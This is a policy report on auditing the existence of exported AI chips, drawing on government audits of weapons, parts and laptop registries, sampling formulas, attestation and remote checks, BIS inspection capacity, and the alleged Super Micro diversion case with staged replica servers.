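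The Defense Department's office of inspector general (DoD OIG, 2024) found in January 2024 that inventory counts were overdue for $1.005 billion of the $1.699 billion in monitored weapons in Ukraine, or 59 percent by value, as of June 2023. Its *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) reports that the share of overdue items fell from 60 percent in June 2023 to 12 percent in May 2024, even though the number of weapons grew by nearly two-thirds.

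Most of the improvement came from paperwork that Ukraine supplied. US staff couldn't travel freely in a war zone, so Ukrainian forces counted the weapons and sent in serial numbers every quarter for US officials to compare with the database. US officials also took weapons that Ukraine reported as fired, lost or destroyed off the overdue list, which lowers the overdue rate without anyone locating a weapon. Removing weapons that no longer exist was probably right, but such reports can be wrong. Ukrainian forces later reported having 421 items that they had listed as lost, destroyed or used.

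As far as anyone knows, the high overdue rates did not reflect large-scale theft. Lead Inspector General's *Operation Atlantic Resolve* (2026) reports that the Defense Department had found no credible evidence of illicit diversion by June 2026. However, the department is assessing its own programme, and security restrictions still keep some US inspectors away from the front lines.

The database was weakest on weapons that other countries had passed on. An ally that owns American missiles can give them to Ukraine if the State Department agrees. DoD OIG took a sample of 175 such items from the database:

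- 52 of them, or 30 percent, had no inventory data at all.
- Staff had entered 50, or 29 percent, only after the weapons had arrived and someone had counted them or sent in the documents.
- Of the 50 Stinger missiles in the sample, one had a recorded initial count.

Records of direct deliveries were far better. A separate sample of more recent deliveries included 141 items that didn't come through allies. Staff had entered 137 of them within 45 days of transfer, and 100 of those within a week.

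Some entries may describe weapons that never arrived. In September 2023, staff added entries for a batch of Stinger missiles and launch equipment that the State Department had approved for transfer from an ally. Eight months later, 99 percent of the batch had no inventory data, and a US official in the donor country believed that the ally had never sent it. Export licences likewise record approved transfers, which may never take place.

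Both samples came from the database, so they couldn't include weapons missing from it. The Ukrainian counts did reveal some, including night-vision devices that the United States had supplied, but the number is redacted in the public version of the evaluation.

The spare parts for the F-35 fighter are an even more extreme case, because nobody can calculate an error rate for them. The Pentagon owns the parts, and contractors manage them at more than 50 sites around the world. GAO's *F-35 Program* (2023) reports about a million lost parts worth $85 million, and says the Pentagon had reviewed the circumstances of 2 percent of them. Calculating a rate also requires the total number of parts, but the programme office couldn't give their number, cost or locations even after spending about $12 million on an inventory, according to AviationPros' *Pentagon Cannot Account for Thousands of F-35 Parts,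 GAO Says*. It relied on records from its contractor, Lockheed Martin, instead. The lost parts were worth an average of $85 each, so many must be small, and the total is a poor guide to how often an engine goes missing.

### Computers in storerooms

Government laptops are cheaper than AI chips, but somewhat comparable because they're computers with individual asset numbers. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, couldn't account for 74 of 2,400 newly bought laptops, or 3.1 percent. Federal Reserve OIG's *The CFPB Can Enhance Its Processes for Storing and Disposing* (2025) lists the weaknesses that may have been responsible: one person received deliveries alone, staff were slow to record the laptops, and the storerooms had ordinary keys and few cameras.

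The bureau then had two people check each delivery, put card readers on every storeroom and counted its unassigned devices monthly. In February 2025, its system listed 18 of its 1,671 unassigned devices as missing and another 17 as in unknown locations, or 2.1 percent in total. Staff later accounted for 15 of the 17 and reported the other two missing, which lowered the figure to about 1.2 percent. The new controls probably helped, but the two years aren't strictly comparable, because the earlier figure covers new laptops and the later one includes old phones and tablets. The inspector general also took the 2025 numbers from the bureau's system and didn't count the devices independently.

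An average error rate can hide where the errors are concentrated. *Department of Interior Computers Missing, Report Finds* (Prince, 2009) describes an audit in which the US Interior Department couldn't locate roughly 18 percent of a sample of 2,500 computers. More than 97 percent of the missing computers belonged to a single agency, the Fish and Wildlife Service. The 18 percent figure therefore overstated the error rate for the rest of the department and greatly understated it for the Fish and Wildlife Service. Similarly, if a cloud company published only its average, readers couldn't tell if one site had terrible records and the other twenty had good ones.

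For chips inside servers, the closest parallel is an inspector general's audit of how the FBI handles storage drives, described in Tom's Hardware's *Inspector General points out serious security gaps*. The FBI put asset tags on computers but not on the drives inside them. Staff at its storage facility sometimes received computers and servers with the drives already missing, and didn't ask what had happened to them. A registry of computers would still have been accurate in those cases, even though the drives were gone.

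### The results side by side

| Records | Population | What the auditors or researchers checked | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force equipment, Eglin | 140 items | 58 records and 38 objects | 24% of records had no item; 4 of 38 objects not properly recorded | GAO |
| Air Force equipment, San Antonio | 1,085 items | 68 records and 36 objects | 46% of records wrong, including 16% with the item missing; 27 of 36 objects untraceable | GAO |
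| Air Force vehicles and similar items, two bases | 2,175 items | 134 records | No existence errors | GAO |
| Monitored weapons in Ukraine | Not public | The whole database | 12% overdue for a count, May 2024 | DoD OIG |
| Weapons that allies passed to Ukraine | Not public | 175 records | 30% with no inventory data | DoD OIG |
| New laptops at a US regulator, 2022 | 2,400 laptops | The whole purchase | 3.1% unaccounted for | Federal Reserve OIG |
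| Unassigned devices at the same regulator, 2025 | 1,671 devices | The regulator's own monthly counts | About 1.2% missing | Federal Reserve OIG |
| Interior Department computers, 2009 | Not given | 2,500 computers | About 18% not located | Prince |
| Stock at 37 shops | Nearly 370,000 records | Recorded against actual quantities | 65% inaccurate | DeHoratius and Raman |

The numbers in the last column can't be ranked against each other, because "overdue", "wrong" and "missing" are different failures. The two Ukraine rows measure how well officials kept up with their counting, and neither is an existence error rate.

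### How honest records go wrong

Late entry is the simplest cause. Federal Reserve OIG (2026) found that part of the Federal Reserve Board bought 677 laptops for $1.447 million in June 2025 and left them in their boxes for eight months without properly inventorying them. During that time, all 677 counted as completeness errors, and a thief could have taken some without creating a discrepancy. GAO found 917 assets, worth about $109 million, that Defense Department officials had failed to record or arrange delivery of on time. Deadlines help. The consumer bureau gives its staff 24 hours to enter small deliveries and five business days to enter large ones, and in 2024 they entered its laptops and tablets within one business day.

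Counting, like data entry, can fall behind. The weapons-monitoring programme that struggled in Ukraine also struggled in Israel, where auditors blamed too few staff and wartime changes, according to Defense News' *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (2025).

Errors also arise when people move items without telling the record keeper, as with the items that contractors returned from Eglin. Departing employees cause many other errors of this kind. About 22,000 people, who together held more than 32,000 items, left the Internal Revenue Service between April and July 2025, and hundreds kept their laptops and phones, according to Accounting Today's *Some IRS employees kept laptops and phones after resigning* (2026). The US National Archives still listed former employees as holding equipment, and thousands of its records had no asset tag, user or location. NARA OIG's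 *Evaluation of NARA's Information Technology Inventory* (2026) traces these gaps to a change of contractor.

Old equipment is a problem because organisations are slow to deal with it. At the consumer bureau, 926 of the 1,671 unassigned devices were waiting for disposal, and staff had to count all of them every month. In October 2022, more than 19,000 F-35 parts were waiting for the programme office to decide what to do with them, some for up to five years, according to GAO. Registries can also list items that no longer exist. In 2022 and 2023, Ukrainian forces fired Javelin and Stinger missiles without recording the serial numbers, so those missiles stayed in the database.

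There is less evidence about duplicates, because none of these audits reports how many items had two entries. The Air Force's stock system had a similar problem at San Antonio, where six of the 36 objects could have matched any of several entries with the same stock number. Transfers between registries can create true duplicates. When an ally gives a missile to Ukraine, officials have to remove it from one country's list and add it to another's. If they add it without removing it, the missile is on both lists.

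The hardest cause of errors to fix is split responsibility. DoD OIG interviewed staff at 13 US offices in countries that had passed weapons to Ukraine. Nine of the offices had no part in the decisions to transfer weapons, and only two consistently heard when a shipment left. The State Department, which approves the transfers, had stopped sending its approvals to the database's managers because the documents were introducing errors. A chip registry, likewise, may not become more accurate just by receiving more data. In the F-35 programme, the contractor and the Defense Department had argued since 2015 about how to classify the parts, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the programme office had no independent way to check the losses contractors reported.

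Such arguments can continue through several generations of equipment. According to GAO, the Defense Department's auditors have reported a serious weakness in the department's records of contractor-held property every year since 2001. DoD OIG's *Audit of DoD Efforts to Remediate Financial Statement Material Weaknesses* (2025) examined the attempts to fix this weakness. The department's reporting still needed improvement, according to DefenseScoop's *IG audit reveals gaps in DOD's accounting for government property*.

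### How far this carries over to AI chips

AI chips differ from most of these items in price, number and the fact that they're usually on a network.

An AI chip costs many times as much as the lost F-35 parts, which averaged $85, or the forgotten laptops, which averaged about $2,100, so its owner should keep more careful records. But a high price also makes theft more attractive, and it doesn't help an outside agency that depends on other people to report. The monitored weapons in Ukraine included missiles worth over $500,000 each, and officials still missed most of their counting deadlines at first.

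The small number of items helps more. At eight chips per server, ten thousand chips fill 1,250 servers, and a few technicians could check them all in a reasonable time. No chain of shops could often do that for its hundreds of thousands of stock records. Customers in shops also put goods back in the wrong place, which doesn't happen to chips in a data centre. The 65 percent retail figure is therefore a poor guide to chip registries.

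The network makes the biggest difference, because servers can be scanned every night and oscilloscopes can't. In a data centre that runs these scans, errors should be concentrated among the chips they miss, namely new deliveries, spares, failed boards and retired servers. The consumer bureau's devices were in a similar position, unassigned and in storerooms, and with locked rooms and monthly counts the bureau was missing about 1 percent of them. That seems a reasonable starting guess for a careful operator's spare chips. The error rate for its running chips should be lower, though this is an inference from how the scans work and nobody has published a measurement.

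A government registry would have fewer of these advantages, because it would depend on other people's reports. The allied transfers to Ukraine are the best comparison, because a weapon that passes from one government to another is roughly like a server that passes from a distributor to a reseller and then abroad. If the registry has good records of direct sales but bad records of resales, as happened with the weapons, its average error rate will seem acceptable even though the errors are concentrated in resales, the part of the trade that worries BIS most.

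The Air Force's stock system also closely resembles BIS's new monthly reports, which lack serial numbers and don't track equipment after delivery. GAO's results at Eglin and San Antonio suggest how inaccurate such a list becomes once equipment starts to move, although the percentages reflect two contractors' sites and the Air Force's failure to process returns.

Even a low error rate may be too high for export control. If registries covered all of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by late 2025, and 1 percent of the entries were honest existence errors, 150,000 H100-equivalents would appear to be missing. That is about 200 times the size at which the November rule begins to treat a data centre as large. Smuggled chips could be hidden among those errors without changing the rate much, so an agency would have to find out what happened to individual missing chips, starting with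 the resold ones.

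## Planning and carrying out a physical audit

The most direct way to find out whether a chip is missing is to go to the data centre and look. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce rules on AI hardware, rates physical inspection as usable today, but labour-intensive and unable to monitor a site continuously. An auditor may have only a few days to check thousands of chips, so the result depends heavily on how she prepares.

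### Before the visit

The hardware in a data centre keeps changing during an audit. If the operator exports the registry on Monday and the auditor counts on Thursday, every repair and delivery in between will look like an error. The auditor therefore first sets a cut-off, such as 6 p.m. on 1 March, and asks for the registry as it stood then. The operator either stops moving hardware until she has finished or logs each movement, so that she can work out where every chip was at the cut-off.

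The auditor should have her copy of the registry before anyone at the site knows which chips she will check. Staff who learn the selection early could correct only those entries, or bring only those chips back to the site.

She also needs a rack map, which shows the position of each server. Avellar and Grunewald would have the company send it in advance, along with the export licence, the end-use statement, the shipping and receiving logs, and the names and credentials of the staff who will accompany the inspectors. The auditor can then find some problems before she travels. For example, if the receiving logs list 2,600 servers and the registry lists 2,500, she can ask about the other 100. She should also compare the rack map with the building's floor plan to check for missing rooms, which she would otherwise leave out of the audit.

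BIS inspectors depend heavily on the operator's list, because licence files and export filings show past shipments rather than current stock. Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring inventory records from more companies, as BIS did from the Data Center Validated End Users before it abolished that scheme. They point out that a visit can expose a large violation even without such records. For example, an inspector who knows that a company bought thousands of chips can see that its building is too small to hold them without checking serial numbers.

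### How many chips to check

Take a data centre with 20,000 chips in 2,500 servers, eight to a server. An auditor who can't check them all can take a random sample, and its size depends on how large a loss she wants to be able to detect. A standard formula is:

n = (1 − β^(1/d)) × (N − (d − 1)/2)

N is the number of chips in the registry, d is the number missing, and n is the number the auditor has to check. β is the risk she accepts that her sample will include none of the missing chips.

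The derivation starts with the probability that a random sample of n chips leaves out any particular chip, which is 1 − n/N. If d chips are missing, the sample leaves out all of them with probability roughly (1 − n/N)^d. The true probability is slightly lower, because each missing chip left out makes the others a little more likely to be in the sample. Replacing N with N − (d − 1)/2 corrects for this almost exactly. Setting the result equal to β and solving for n gives the formula. Vets use the same formula to decide how many animals in a herd to test for a disease.

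Now suppose 25 whole servers, containing 200 chips, are missing and the auditor accepts a 5 percent risk. Then β^(1/d) is 0.05^(1/200), or about 0.98513, and n is 0.01487 × 19,900.5, which rounds up to 296. If she picks 296 chips at random from the registry, she has a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of the missing 200.

If she instead picked 37 servers at random and checked all eight chips in each, she would save some walking and still check 296 chips, but she would have only about a 31 percent chance of detecting the loss. Either sample would include about three missing chips on average. Because whole servers are missing, though, the 37-server sample would include missing chips eight at a time or not at all. She would be making only 37 random choices from 2,500 servers, and the chance that she would avoid all 25 missing servers is about (1 − 37/2,488)^25, or 69 percent.

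The 296 random chips will be in about 281 different servers, which is also how many servers she would have to pick for a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the 25 missing ones. When whole servers are missing, her chance of finding one depends on how many servers she visits, so checking one chip in each is as good as checking all eight.

Checking all eight chips in each of the 37 servers would work much better against a thief who had taken one chip from each of 200 servers, detecting the loss more than 95 percent of the time. But people mostly sell and ship AI chips as servers, so an auditor looking for diversion should expect whole servers to be missing.

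The sample needed for a 95 percent chance of detection falls quickly as the loss grows:

| Servers missing | Chips missing | Random chips to check | Servers to visit, checking one chip in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6,246 | 2,375 |
| 5 | 40 | 1,442 | 1,126 |
| 25 | 200 | 296 | 281 |
| 125 | 1,000 | 59 | 58 |

The auditor would have to visit nearly every server to detect the loss of a single one, so the operator's nightly scans are better suited to that job. Detecting a loss of 750 chips takes a sample of only 79. If the 750 missing chips were H100s, they would supply roughly as much computing power as a data centre can provide to companies headquartered in China and other restricted countries before the November rule requires a licence.

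The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every missing chip she checks. If she mistakes dummies in the racks for real chips half the time, she needs about twice the sample, and if she always does, no sample is large enough. Finding a missing chip also doesn't prove theft. If 1 percent of the entries are honest mistakes, 296 checks will turn up about three of them.

### Counting in both directions

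On site, the auditor first checks that the chips in the records exist, by looking for each sampled chip in its recorded position. If a chip isn't there, she notes that and moves on, without accepting a neighbouring chip in its place.

To test completeness, she picks rack positions at random, writes down what is in them and only then looks for the matching records. This sample has to be random too, or she can't project the results onto the rest of the site. GAO couldn't project its results from the two Air Force contractors because its auditors hadn't picked the objects at random. The sample-size formula still works, with N as the number of rack positions and d as the number that hold unlisted hardware.

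Chips in storerooms, in loading bays and on repair benches need a separate count. If 200 of the 20,000 chips are spares, a random sample of 296 will include only about three of them, even though most errors are probably among the spares. The auditor can check all 200 instead.

### Testing identity

The auditor also has to identify the chips she inspects. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends giving each chip a unique identifier so that inspectors can confirm that the right chips are present, as well as the right number.

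Checking serial numbers gives an auditor only limited evidence that the registered chips are present. To read a chip's own number rather than the server's, the auditor must either have the server shut down and opened or get the number from the driver, which means trusting the operator's software. Even a printed number that matches the registry shows only that the object being inspected has a label with that number.

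Attestation adds proof that a genuine, working chip with a particular key has just answered. But if the auditor sends the request over the data centre's network, she can't be sure that the reply came from the server she is looking at. A dishonest operator could forward the request to the real chip in another country and pass back its answer. To rule this out, she can have the server's network cables unplugged, connect her own laptop directly and send a new request. She may as well test all eight chips while connected, since this takes little extra time and would reveal any missing from the server.

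| What is in the rack | Serial-number check | Attestation over a direct connection |
|---|---|---|
| The right chip, working | Passes | Passes |
| A dummy with a real chip's label | Passes, unless the label looks tampered with | No reply |
| A genuine chip with another chip's label | Passes, unless the label looks tampered with | Wrong key, if the auditor has the maker's list of keys |
| The right chip, but dead | Passes | No reply |
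| A dummy, with the real chip answering from abroad | Passes, unless the label looks tampered with | No reply, though a request over the operator's network could pass |

A dead chip and a dummy both fail to respond, so the auditor has to examine any unresponsive hardware by hand. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to test whether equipment works, look closely at labels and check the credentials of the people showing them round. They cite the Super Micro case, in which prosecutors allege that smugglers staged dummy servers for an inspection.

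At an assumed 15 minutes per server, checking 281 servers would take one team about 70 hours, or two teams four to five days.

### Resolving differences and reporting

For each difference, the auditor asks the operator for an explanation and for evidence she can check with someone else. If the operator says a chip is away for repair, the repair firm should be able to show it. If the chip is supposedly in another building, a colleague can go and look. A missing chip may be one of a group, so she should also immediately check the rest of its server and other servers from the same delivery. She sets a deadline and lists any differences still unexplained by then in her report.

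Some checks will be inconclusive, and the audit report needs a category for them. BIS already has one for its end-use checks, in which officials look into a foreign buyer of controlled goods, usually by visiting. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes the three ratings BIS uses. "Favorable" means the buyer is complying with the licence and the rules. "Unfavorable" means there are signs of diversion or another violation. "Unverified" means the officer couldn't complete the check, for example because the buyer refused to cooperate or nobody could find the business.

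The audit covered checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Of the 676 checks, 544 were favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. The failure rate would be about 6 percent if the unverified checks counted as passes and almost 20 percent if they counted as failures. An auditor of chips should likewise report untested chips separately rather than count them as passes or failures.

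Avellar and Grunewald propose a final report that would list the number and serial numbers of the chips verified, any discrepancies, the explanations or corrective actions offered, and recommendations for further review. Inspectors would also upload timestamped, geotagged photographs and screenshots of the matching inventory records. Adding the cut-off, the sampling method and the denominator of every error rate would help another auditor repeat the work.

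Evidence is easy to lose after an inspection. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reviewed 157 of the 676 checks and found that 111 (71 percent) had no shipping records or other supporting evidence in BIS's case system. Staff later produced documents for 79 of these, but couldn't find even the officer's trip report for seven. The 157 included every unfavorable and unverified check but only 25 favorable ones, so the 71 percent isn't an estimate for BIS checks in general. But BIS was most likely to need evidence later for the unfavorable and unverified checks.

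### Cameras, video walkthroughs and random returns

Avellar and Grunewald compare on-site inspection with three methods that spare the auditor the trip. They rate each method's maturity, its effectiveness and the access it requires:

| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive |
| Fixed cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for set-up only |
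| Auditor-directed video walkthrough | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return requests | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |

"High" means that a method is hard to evade even for buyers with state backing, and "medium" means that a sophisticated evader could evade it. The ratings are the two authors' judgment and aren't based on tests. "High" seems generous for an on-site inspection in which the inspector only reads labels, but it's easier to defend if she also uses attestation.

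Fixed cameras have precedents in arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) watches nuclear material with cameras in housings that show signs of tampering, and UN inspectors in Iraq put remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands. A camera on a data-centre ceiling is better at showing that nobody has moved a rack since the last visit than at identifying chips, because it can't read the number on a chip inside a server. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that remote checks could follow up on-site inspections in this way.

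The main danger is a fake video feed, since software can now generate convincing video in real time. Avellar and Grunewald recommend using encrypted streams that the auditor controls and placing each camera in view of another. Each camera would hold a cryptographic certificate that identifies it as the source of the footage. They also suggest adding laser scanners that detect movement around the racks, so a cheat would have to fool two kinds of sensor. The certificate wouldn't help against a genuine camera pointed at dummy servers. Suitable equipment may also be hard to find, as the cameras the IAEA uses aren't commercially available. Avellar and Grunewald found one off-the-shelf model that looked suitable, but couldn't confirm that it adds the time and place to its footage.

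In a video walkthrough, an employee carries the camera and the auditor directs him, for example to go to a particular rack, open a server or hold up a code she has just made up. Unpredictable requests make it much harder to pass off a prerecorded or synthetic video as live. Walkthroughs suit sites where nobody can install fixed cameras, and suspicious cases that need a quick look. The auditor can choose her sample as freely as she could in person, but she can't feel whether a label is loose or plug in her own laptop.

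A random return request instead gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship the chip to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Meeting the deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country, but a flight from southern China to Singapore takes about four hours, so an owner might get a smuggled chip back in time. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore require an established carrier such as FedEx or DHL, which makes it harder to send the parcel from somewhere else unnoticed. If the chip arrives late, damaged or not at all, BIS investigates. If a chip can't be removed from its board, the owner would have to send the whole board, and the embassy would need a compatible server to test it by attestation.

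Avellar and Grunewald argue that returning chips would hardly burden data centres, because technicians already swap out failed chips and returns would add only a small fraction to the number of swaps. BIS could also lend the owner a replacement from a reserve stock.

The burden depends on how many chips BIS requests. At the supercomputing centre's replacement rate of 0.45 percent a year, the data centre with 20,000 chips would normally replace about 90. Requesting nine chips would increase that number by a tenth, but nine random chips have less than a 9 percent chance of including at least one of the 200 missing chips. Requesting 296 would give a 95 percent chance but more than quadruple the number of chips removed from servers that year.

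Random returns look much better when requested across a whole country. If companies there hold a million AI chips and 1 percent are missing, about 300 requests give a 95 percent chance of selecting a missing chip. Those requests would cover less than 7 percent of the 4,500 chips the companies would replace anyway. BIS would then have one owner to investigate, but would know little about the other 9,999 missing chips.

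These methods can be combined. Avellar and Grunewald would reserve on-site inspections for high-risk exports and for anomalies found by cheaper methods, such as video or delay-based location checks.

### How much BIS can inspect

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. It did 54 before deciding on a licence and 1,786 after shipment. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, it averaged about 1,500 checks a year (2,988 in total). But end-use checks cover many kinds of controlled goods, including firearms, so only some concern AI chips.

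Export control officers, whom BIS posts to US embassies and consulates, did about 88 percent of the 2025 checks. According to a proposed amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), there were 11 of these officers in 2025, leaving dozens of countries uncovered. That works out to nearly 150 checks per officer that year, or about three a week. At that pace, an officer could not also spend several days testing servers at one data centre.

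Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, his July testimony as head of BIS, asked Congress to fund an increase in enforcement officials stationed overseas from 25 to 65. It is unclear where the 25 comes from, because Representative Kamlager-Dove still gave the number of export control officers as 11 in February 2026, while welcoming a 23 percent increase in BIS's budget. The 25 may include posts funded by that budget increase but not yet filled, or other kinds of official. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* describes the 40 extra posts as export control officers, which suggests that the 25 are mostly officers too.

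BIS's enforcement budget is growing from a low base. It was $87 million in fiscal year 2025, according to *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026). Peters, who runs enforcement at BIS, told Congress that its resources were "spread thin". Kessler gives a figure of $122 million for 2026 and asked for $301 million for 2027, which would raise enforcement positions from 299 to 669. But the workload is growing too. BIS cited the risk of diversion when it added licence requirements for five more countries in November, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Newly licensed shipments are obvious candidates for checks.

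More officers won't help much if BIS sends them to the wrong places. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General interviewed the eight specialists who chose the Russia and Belarus checks, and found that they searched through millions of shipping records largely by hand. One looked at shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back up to five years. Most didn't know about or didn't use BIS's main guide to choosing high-risk shipments.

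Its auditors also criticised BIS for checking less than 1 percent of exported items. BIS replied that most US exports aren't under its jurisdiction, and that many others, such as farm products, pose little risk. The sampling formula partly supports BIS, because in a large population the chance of finding a bad shipment depends mainly on the number of random checks and the share of shipments that are bad. If 1 percent of 10,000 high-risk shipments were diverted, 294 random checks would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one diverted shipment. But BIS doesn't choose its checks at random, so it can't use the results to estimate how common diversion is. And an agency that wants to catch most smugglers, rather than just one, needs to check a large share of the risky shipments.

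The inspector general recommended that BIS work out how many high-risk shipments it should check. BIS refused, arguing that an arbitrary target would push officers to rush. That is a fair worry about quotas, but BIS could avoid an arbitrary number by deciding what rate of diversion it wants to be able to detect and calculating the sample size from that. It could draw part of the sample at random to estimate the overall diversion rate and choose the rest by risk.

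### Who should do the audit

BIS is the obvious choice for auditing suspicious cases, because it can impose penalties after a failed audit and doesn't lose a customer by reporting one. But its officers can't routinely audit every large data centre, and government inspectors aren't always well prepared or impartial. GAO examined checks on firearms exports by staff of the International Trade Administration (ITA), a Commerce Department agency that promotes US exports. It found that, without guidance from BIS, there was no reasonable assurance that these staff were qualified or checked impartially.

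Exporters know the hardware best, and a chipmaker probably has the list of device keys. Nvidia plans to inspect hardware at customers' sites after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, but it hasn't disclosed its enforcement procedures or any penalties for customers who fail to comply. But an exporter that finds diversion may lose a buyer, and it acquires the "knowledge" that can make it liable for later sales to that buyer. An inspector who doesn't look hard would be difficult to catch.

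Self-certification would rely even more on trust. A July 2025 U.S. House draft of the *Chip Security Act* (2025) allowed exported chips to be secured through either on-site audits or periodic certificates from US-headquartered companies that all their chips were accounted for. Before accepting certificates, the Commerce Secretary would have to be satisfied that the company had continuous and secure control of the chips. That might be reasonable for a large cloud provider with nightly scans, but someone outside the company should still check a sample.

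The third option is an accredited auditor, a private firm that BIS would approve to do inspections. No such accreditation exists yet for export control. Avellar and Grunewald favour the idea because it would allow more inspections without a large increase in government staff. Grunewald had already set out the proposal in a separate report with Onni Aarne, so the two reports aren't independent endorsements. The data centre or the exporter could pay for the audit.

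If the data centre also chooses the auditor, however, a firm known for finding problems may get less work. BIS could avoid this by assigning auditors from an approved list and collecting the fees from the companies. It could also draw the samples, so that neither the auditor nor the operator decides which chips to check.

Whoever carries out the audit, advance notice gives a dishonest operator time to prepare. BIS specialists normally notify the foreign government or the company before a check, and officers arrange the visit with them. An unannounced visit would leave less time to prepare, but US officials still need permission to enter a site abroad, and an auditor who arrives without a registry or a rack map can't do much. BIS could make short-notice access a condition of the export licence and require companies to file their registries regularly, so that inspectors already have a recent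 copy. Inspectors could then give a day's notice and keep the sample secret until they reach the racks.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a four-level assurance framework, proposed by Brundage and colleagues, that goes further. Its top level combines short-notice inspections with hardware attestation, destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception. The framework's developers consider this level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible", although short-notice visits and attestation are already possible separately.

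Accredited firms that BIS assigns and supervises look like the best of the three options for routine audits, with BIS's own officers auditing the most suspicious sites. BIS would have to repeat some of the firms' audits to keep them honest, and the same formula gives the number. If the firms did 500 audits a year and 25 of them were unreliable, BIS would need to repeat 56, chosen at random, for a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the unreliable ones.

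## Inspections that missed diverted chips

Since late 2025, prosecutors in the United States and Taiwan have announced at least four cases involving AI chips that allegedly went to China while paperwork listed them elsewhere. In the largest, the Super Micro case, prosecutors say smugglers filled warehouses with fake servers to get past inspectors. The other three cases mostly involve false documents. At least two of the 16 defendants have pleaded guilty. The claims against the others are still allegations.

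### Replica servers in the Super Micro case

A company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of AI servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025, ostensibly for its own use. In the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors accuse three men of conspiring to divert servers: Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Super Micro; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker whom they call a "fixer". Liaw and Chang allegedly directed the buyer's executives to place the orders. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them to its site in Taiwan before delivering them to the buyer. The buyer then allegedly had a logistics company repackage them in unmarked boxes and ship them to China.

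Prosecutors identify the buyer only as "Company-1". Blockport's *Three Tied to Super Micro, OBON Indicted in Nvidia Chip Case* describes it as a Thai firm, but the Justice Department's statement doesn't confirm this. Super Micro's sales records could have listed the correct serial numbers, price and buyer, and been wrong only about who would use the servers and where.

Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious. As the orders grew, they put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a detailed account of the indictment. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted, and that Chang helped the buyer control what auditors could see, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases to suggest that the buyer had enough data-centre space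 for its purchases. The staff had apparently asked about space, which was a good question, but an auditor needs to confirm a lease with the landlord because a copy supplied by the buyer is only another statement by the buyer.

The buyer was supposedly keeping the servers in storage. Prosecutors say that the defendants staged thousands of non-working replicas there, some of them for an audit by Super Micro in August 2025, after the real servers had gone to China. *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI* (Scannell, 2026), citing the indictment, reports that on one occasion an auditor was "off-site enjoying entertainment paid for" by the buyer, and Sun supplied photos and videos of the staged servers. Sun allegedly chose what the camera showed, whereas in a proper video walkthrough the auditor would choose.

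In December 2025, the Commerce Department arranged a post-shipment verification, an end-use check done after export. Sun and another broker allegedly prepared some of the replicas from August for this visit too, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers and packing the replicas in Super Micro's boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed them at work.

It isn't clear whether the government inspectors were fooled. The Justice Department describes an "attempt to pass" the inspection but doesn't give the result. Prosecutors filed the indictment about three months later, so officials may already have had doubts when they arrived. The department also doesn't say what first exposed the scheme. The failure inside Super Micro is clearer. If the allegations are true, compliance staff were right to be suspicious, but colleagues who wanted the sales got around them.

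A replica can't answer an attestation request. An auditor could have picked five servers at random, had them unpacked and switched on, and tested them over a direct connection. If half the servers in the warehouse were replicas, she would have had a 97 percent chance of picking at least one, and if all of them were, the first test would have exposed one. A warehouse may not have a suitable power supply for an AI server, in which case the auditor could seal the five servers and have them taken to a data centre for testing.

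The timing of the orders was another sign of diversion, though a weak one. About a fifth of the shipments by value, or $510 million, fell between late April and mid-May 2025, just before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to require licences for Southeast Asia. Liaw had allegedly written to one of the buyer's executives in January, "We need to speed these up before May 13!", according to Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China*. Honest buyers had the same reason to hurry, but an auditor could still use such a surge to decide whom to visit first.

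Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026 and is due to be sentenced in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). His plea doesn't prove the case against Liaw and Chang. Liaw pleaded not guilty in April, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026), and Chang had not appeared in court by October. The trial was set for 2 November, according to ServerNews' *Соучредитель Supermicro с соучастником отрицают участие в контрабанде ИИ-чипов NVIDIA в Китай*, but *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that it has moved to March 2027. No court document cited here confirms the new date.

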